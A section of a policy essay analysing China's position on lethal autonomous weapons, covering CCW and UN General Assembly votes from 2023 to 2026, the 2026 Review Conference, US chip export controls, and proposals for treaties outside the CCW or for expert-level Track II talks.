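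A change in relations with Washington would be of limited use for testing whether China's ambiguity is strategic, because American policy also affects the domestic practices. *The US Factor* describes how Chinese strategists reacted to the Pentagon's 2014 "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on AI and robotics to keep the American military ahead, and to two White House reports on AI in 2016. The State Council's plan followed in 2017. Bode, Ducci and Lee (2025), in *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"*, likewise see rivalry in both domestic and foreign policy. So if China changed its wording after a dispute with Washington, the change could have come from the leadership or from ministries and companies responding to the same dispute.

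The best evidence would be the drafts of China's working papers and other agencies' comments on them. If the PLA or an industrial ministry had asked for an extra condition and the foreign ministry had resisted, that would support Qiao-Franco and Bode. An instruction from the leadership to leave a phrase such as "the entire process" undefined would support the strategic reading. Nobody outside has these documents, but researchers could still ask former delegates separately who had to approve their statements, or check whether the wording changes when responsibility moves to another agency while relations with Washington stay much the same.

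Both explanations can be true, and this seems the most likely answer on the public record. Officials with different interests could have settled on a vague compromise, and their superiors could then have kept it because it was useful. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson themselves find that Chinese actors actively debate how to govern military AI, so their account allows for disagreement within the state. Metcalf's work suggests that the Party may also want both autonomous weapons and absolute control, in which case its position would be ambivalent even if all officials agreed. However, a combined explanation fits almost any wording China might adopt, so it does little to help predict the next one.

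Neither side has access to closed military sources. Qiao-Franco and Bode spoke to delegates, who know how China's position was presented in Geneva but may not know, or be free to say, how it was decided in Beijing. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson rely on texts written for others to read. Such texts could exaggerate the debate if academics may discuss ethics freely because they have no influence over weapons, or hide it if the serious disputes take place in classified meetings. Researchers can show that Chinese institutions have different interests and that the wording of China's position leaves room for Chinese weapons, but they cannot yet show who chose that wording or why.

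## China's diplomacy since 2023 and what it shows about the account

In a 2023 study, Qiao-Franco and Bode described a Chinese government that supports a ban in principle while protecting its own weapons programmes. China's votes and statements since then offer a check on that account. If it is right, and the groups behind the policy have kept their influence, China should have continued to endorse a treaty while doing little to bring one about.

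### Support for a treaty, but not yet

In November 2023, China abstained on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution's main practical effect was to have the Secretary-General collect governments' views, and it did not restrict any weapon. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Qiao-Franco and Javadi called the abstention surprising because China had earlier supported a legal ban in the CCW.

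China maintained that support but attached a condition. In October 2024 its delegation told the Assembly's disarmament committee that states needed to negotiate a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and hoped they would soon agree on "definition, characterization and scope" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2024). A year later the delegation supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature" and said states should first seek consensus on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of the rules (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025).

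China can help decide when conditions are ripe, because the CCW works by consensus and China can withhold its agreement on the definition. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks China's own requirement that a weapon have all five features helps keep states divided. China had already asked in 2016 for a definition to come first.

On 6 November 2025, 156 states in the same committee voted to complete the elements of a possible instrument before the CCW's Review Conference a year later. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against, as Mako reports.

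These abstentions conflict less with China's support for a ban than they seem to. In both statements China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum". The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a decision there. A government that wants both a treaty and a veto over its contents has good reason to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has that veto.

### The 2026 Review Conference

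The Group of Governmental Experts finished its work on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the results to a preparatory committee the following week. He said the group had agreed by consensus on a set of elements for an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". The elements include a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. He did not say whether the characterisation contains any of China's five features.

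Austria's delegate was disappointed that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria wanted the Review Conference to order negotiations on a protocol, and warned that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted to leave the methods of human control to each state. It asked for a further mandate that everyone could accept.

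China spoke briefly. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, China welcomed the report and supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". It expected the conference to agree on a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step. This put China closer to Russia than to Austria on procedure, although Russia opposes new law and China says it wants some.

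In 2025 China had wanted consensus on a characterisation before negotiations could begin. The report showed that states had now reached one, and China had joined it. Its delegate could have said that conditions were ripening, but did not mention a binding instrument. China passed up a good opportunity to ask for a treaty, which suggests that it may not have been eager for one. However, the statement was only a few sentences long, and China could still argue that states had not settled the scope of the rules.

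The Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). On the last day, Russia's delegates repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments, and the talks ran past their Friday deadline into the early hours of 21 November.

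The governments finally agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). States have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result.

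China's part in the final bargaining is hard to establish. Neither The Straits Times nor ABC News described its position. China was not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, and it did not veto the compromise. The result resembles China's September request for more work on rules, inside the CCW, on terms that every party could accept. Mako had predicted in March that Chinese delegates would repeat familiar themes throughout the year and that the talks would produce only small changes. Nothing China is known to have said since contradicts that.

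### Do chip controls harden China's position?

Qiao-Franco's 2024 article with Mahmoud Javadi, a researcher on AI governance at Erasmus University Rotterdam, explains the first abstention differently from her earlier work on domestic practices. Qiao-Franco and Javadi describe a "vicious circle". The United States worries that China will put advanced AI into its weapons, so it restricts chip sales, with support from Japan and the Netherlands. These restrictions also affect civilian companies. China then fears even broader controls in the name of national security and cooperates less in arms talks. This increases distrust and gives each side more reason to restrict the other.

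This could well happen with a technology that has so many civilian uses. If a treaty singled out certain kinds of target-recognition software as dangerous, exporting countries could cite it when refusing to sell a Chinese hospital similar software or the chips to run it. Chinese officials have complained about such treatment. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, quote China's stated opposition to "exclusive blocs that maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries".

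The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, and 13 months later China abstained on the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. This timing is consistent with the argument, but because there was no earlier resolution, nobody knows how China would have voted before the controls.

China's other conduct suggests that the 2022 controls changed little. China adopted its narrow definition in 2018, four years earlier. The United States had also restricted chip sales before 2022. Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that in 2015 it stopped Intel and other companies from selling high-end chips to China's supercomputing laboratories, and a year later China called for a binding protocol. At the CCW's previous review conference, held before the 2022 controls, China's disarmament ambassador Li Song urged great powers to "exercise restraint in developing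 AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post. China made much the same appeal in October 2025.

China's vote also did not harden between 2023 and 2025. China abstained on both resolutions, even though the dispute over chips continued in the meantime, with the Dutch government restricting exports of ASML's chip-making machines. Neither of the ministry's two statements mentions chip controls, although diplomats may have reasons not to admit that a trade dispute affects their position on weapons.

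Qiao-Franco and Javadi have better evidence that the controls changed China's industrial policy. They write that China began to support less competitive chip makers, replaced old foreign chips in important military equipment with domestic ones, and let military research proceed without fear of an embargo. If so, controls meant to keep civilian technology out of the Chinese military gave China a reason to connect the two more closely. Their claim that China's military spending in 2022 was a likely response to Western restrictions is less convincing, because the chip controls came only in October of that year and, by their own figures, spending had risen by 63 percent since 2013.

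Given the older ambivalence and China's preference for the CCW, we would expect the same votes even without export controls. The controls may still have strengthened the position of Chinese officials who already distrusted a broad treaty. In that case, the circle would add to the domestic account rather than compete with it. To show more than that, researchers would need testimony from delegates or officials that chip restrictions came up when Beijing decided how to vote.

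Mako expects China to accept stricter norms only under outside pressure, and sees no realistic prospect of it. This is compatible with the idea that pressure makes China less cooperative, because the two claims concern different kinds of pressure. The United States restricts China's access to chips to slow its technological development, and has not offered to lift the restrictions in return for a commitment on weapons. China therefore has little to gain by making concessions in Geneva.

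### Why abstain instead of voting no?

Qiao-Franco's 2025 report with Annelotte van Beek for the LeidenAsiaCentre, a research centre affiliated with Leiden University, suggests some reasons why China did not join Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution. They mostly describe civilian policy, which they call "prudent but accommodative". The government lets the AI industry grow and adds rules when a particular harm appears. In 2018 Li Keqiang, then premier, said it wanted to avoid "imposing a regulatory straitjacket right away". In 2022 regulators required companies to label deepfakes. The State Council planned to submit a general AI law in 2023 and again in 2024, but more urgent economic problems took priority.

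China seems to take a similar line on autonomous weapons, accepting that rules will be necessary, but not yet. Waiting suits weapons less well than deepfakes. Regulators can respond to deepfakes within months of seeing the damage, but a badly designed weapon may first do damage in a war, when governments are least likely to accept new limits.

Qiao-Franco and van Beek also describe Chinese AI policymaking as "highly contested", with many actors involved despite the national government's influence. This agrees with the 2023 study. China might abstain because its ministries cannot agree on a yes or a no, but a united leadership could also choose to abstain to keep its options open. The votes therefore don't show whether competition or deliberate ambiguity explains the policy.

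The report's account of China's foreign partners may be more useful here. Chinese scholars complain that the West stigmatises China and is unwilling to cooperate, and many advise their government to look for partners in the Global South. Qiao-Franco and van Beek expect China to keep shifting its attention there. Since about 2019, Chinese officials have called for equal participation in AI governance.

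Many of these prospective partners want strict rules on autonomous weapons. In her Radboud University interview, which appears to date from 2025, Qiao-Franco says countries in the Global South usually favour a complete ban on use and development. They see more wars, so they could become testing grounds for weapons they cannot yet build themselves. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that asked for negotiations in 2026. By abstaining, China avoided both a no vote, which would have sided it with Washington against governments it is courting, and a yes vote, which would have encouraged a process that might produce a broader ban than it wants.

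### A treaty without the major powers

In 2023, Bode and colleagues, including Qiao-Franco, compared China with Russia and the United States and found that all three were pursuing weapons with more autonomy, despite their different positions in the CCW talks in Geneva. They concluded that agreement in those talks would be difficult, but that regulation was still possible if a state or group of states led a process outside the CCW.

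Some campaigners drew the same conclusion in November 2026. Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, which supports work on international law, said the draft deal seemed designed to trap the talks in a "dysfunctional consensus process" for years, according to The Straits Times.

Such a treaty would cover few of the weapons at issue, because the countries that develop most of them could stay out. China could easily justify refusing to sign while still claiming to support a ban, since it has always said that the CCW is the right forum.

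Bode and colleagues reply that leaving things as they are also has consequences, because without a legal framework the states that develop and use these weapons will continue to shape what counts as enough human control. They also take earlier weapons bans as a guide. Governments negotiated the 1997 convention on anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW, and more than 160 states joined, although China, Russia and the United States never did. But a ban can also lose members. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the convention because of the threat from Russia.

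The reply does not fit easily with AutoNorms' own theory. If norms come largely from what engineers and soldiers do every day, a text that the main developers have not signed may shape norms less than those developers' practices do. The text could still influence those practices through the arms trade. To sell a loitering munition to a member state, a company might have to add a step where the operator approves each target, and it might then find it cheaper to sell that version everywhere. But this would depend on how many members bought such weapons, and the Chinese military could still order a version without the approval step.

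Members would also struggle to check whether others were complying. Qiao-Franco and Javadi point out that software can cross borders with almost no trace and that an AI system may contain millions of lines of code. Inspectors can count launchers, but would find it much harder to tell whether a drone will wait for approval in combat, especially if its owner can change the program after the inspection.

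### Talks between experts

Qiao-Franco and Javadi put more weight on the major powers. They think the United States and China must work together on any new system for controlling dual-use AI, but they doubt that official relations are good enough. They therefore propose starting with unofficial talks, known as Track II diplomacy, among scientists, engineers and business leaders, and call these talks "just a first step". The participants could look for common ground and practical solutions, which governments could later build on in a framework open to all states.

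The Chinese participants would probably have some access to their government, as the experts behind China's civilian AI ethics rules did. That could help an idea from the talks reach Beijing, but it would also make it harder for the other side to tell a participant's own opinion from the official one. Scientists and company directors also cannot promise how the PLA will design a weapon.

In the Radboud University interview, Qiao-Franco says that attending and analysing expert dialogues made her "cautiously positive", because it is clear that no country wants machines to make life-and-death decisions. She also mentions that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But she expects any agreement to set only minimal requirements, and she thinks overly strict rules could be counterproductive because they may limit exploration of what AI can do.

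The consensus Qiao-Franco describes is real but easy to join. A government can reject machines that decide over life and death, yet field a drone that attacks unless its operator objects within a few seconds and argue that a person is in charge. Qiao-Franco also warns that regulation may be meaningless without trust, because no government knows what the others are hiding or how they will behave in a conflict. She sees "a de facto arms race in advanced military technologies" between the United States and China.
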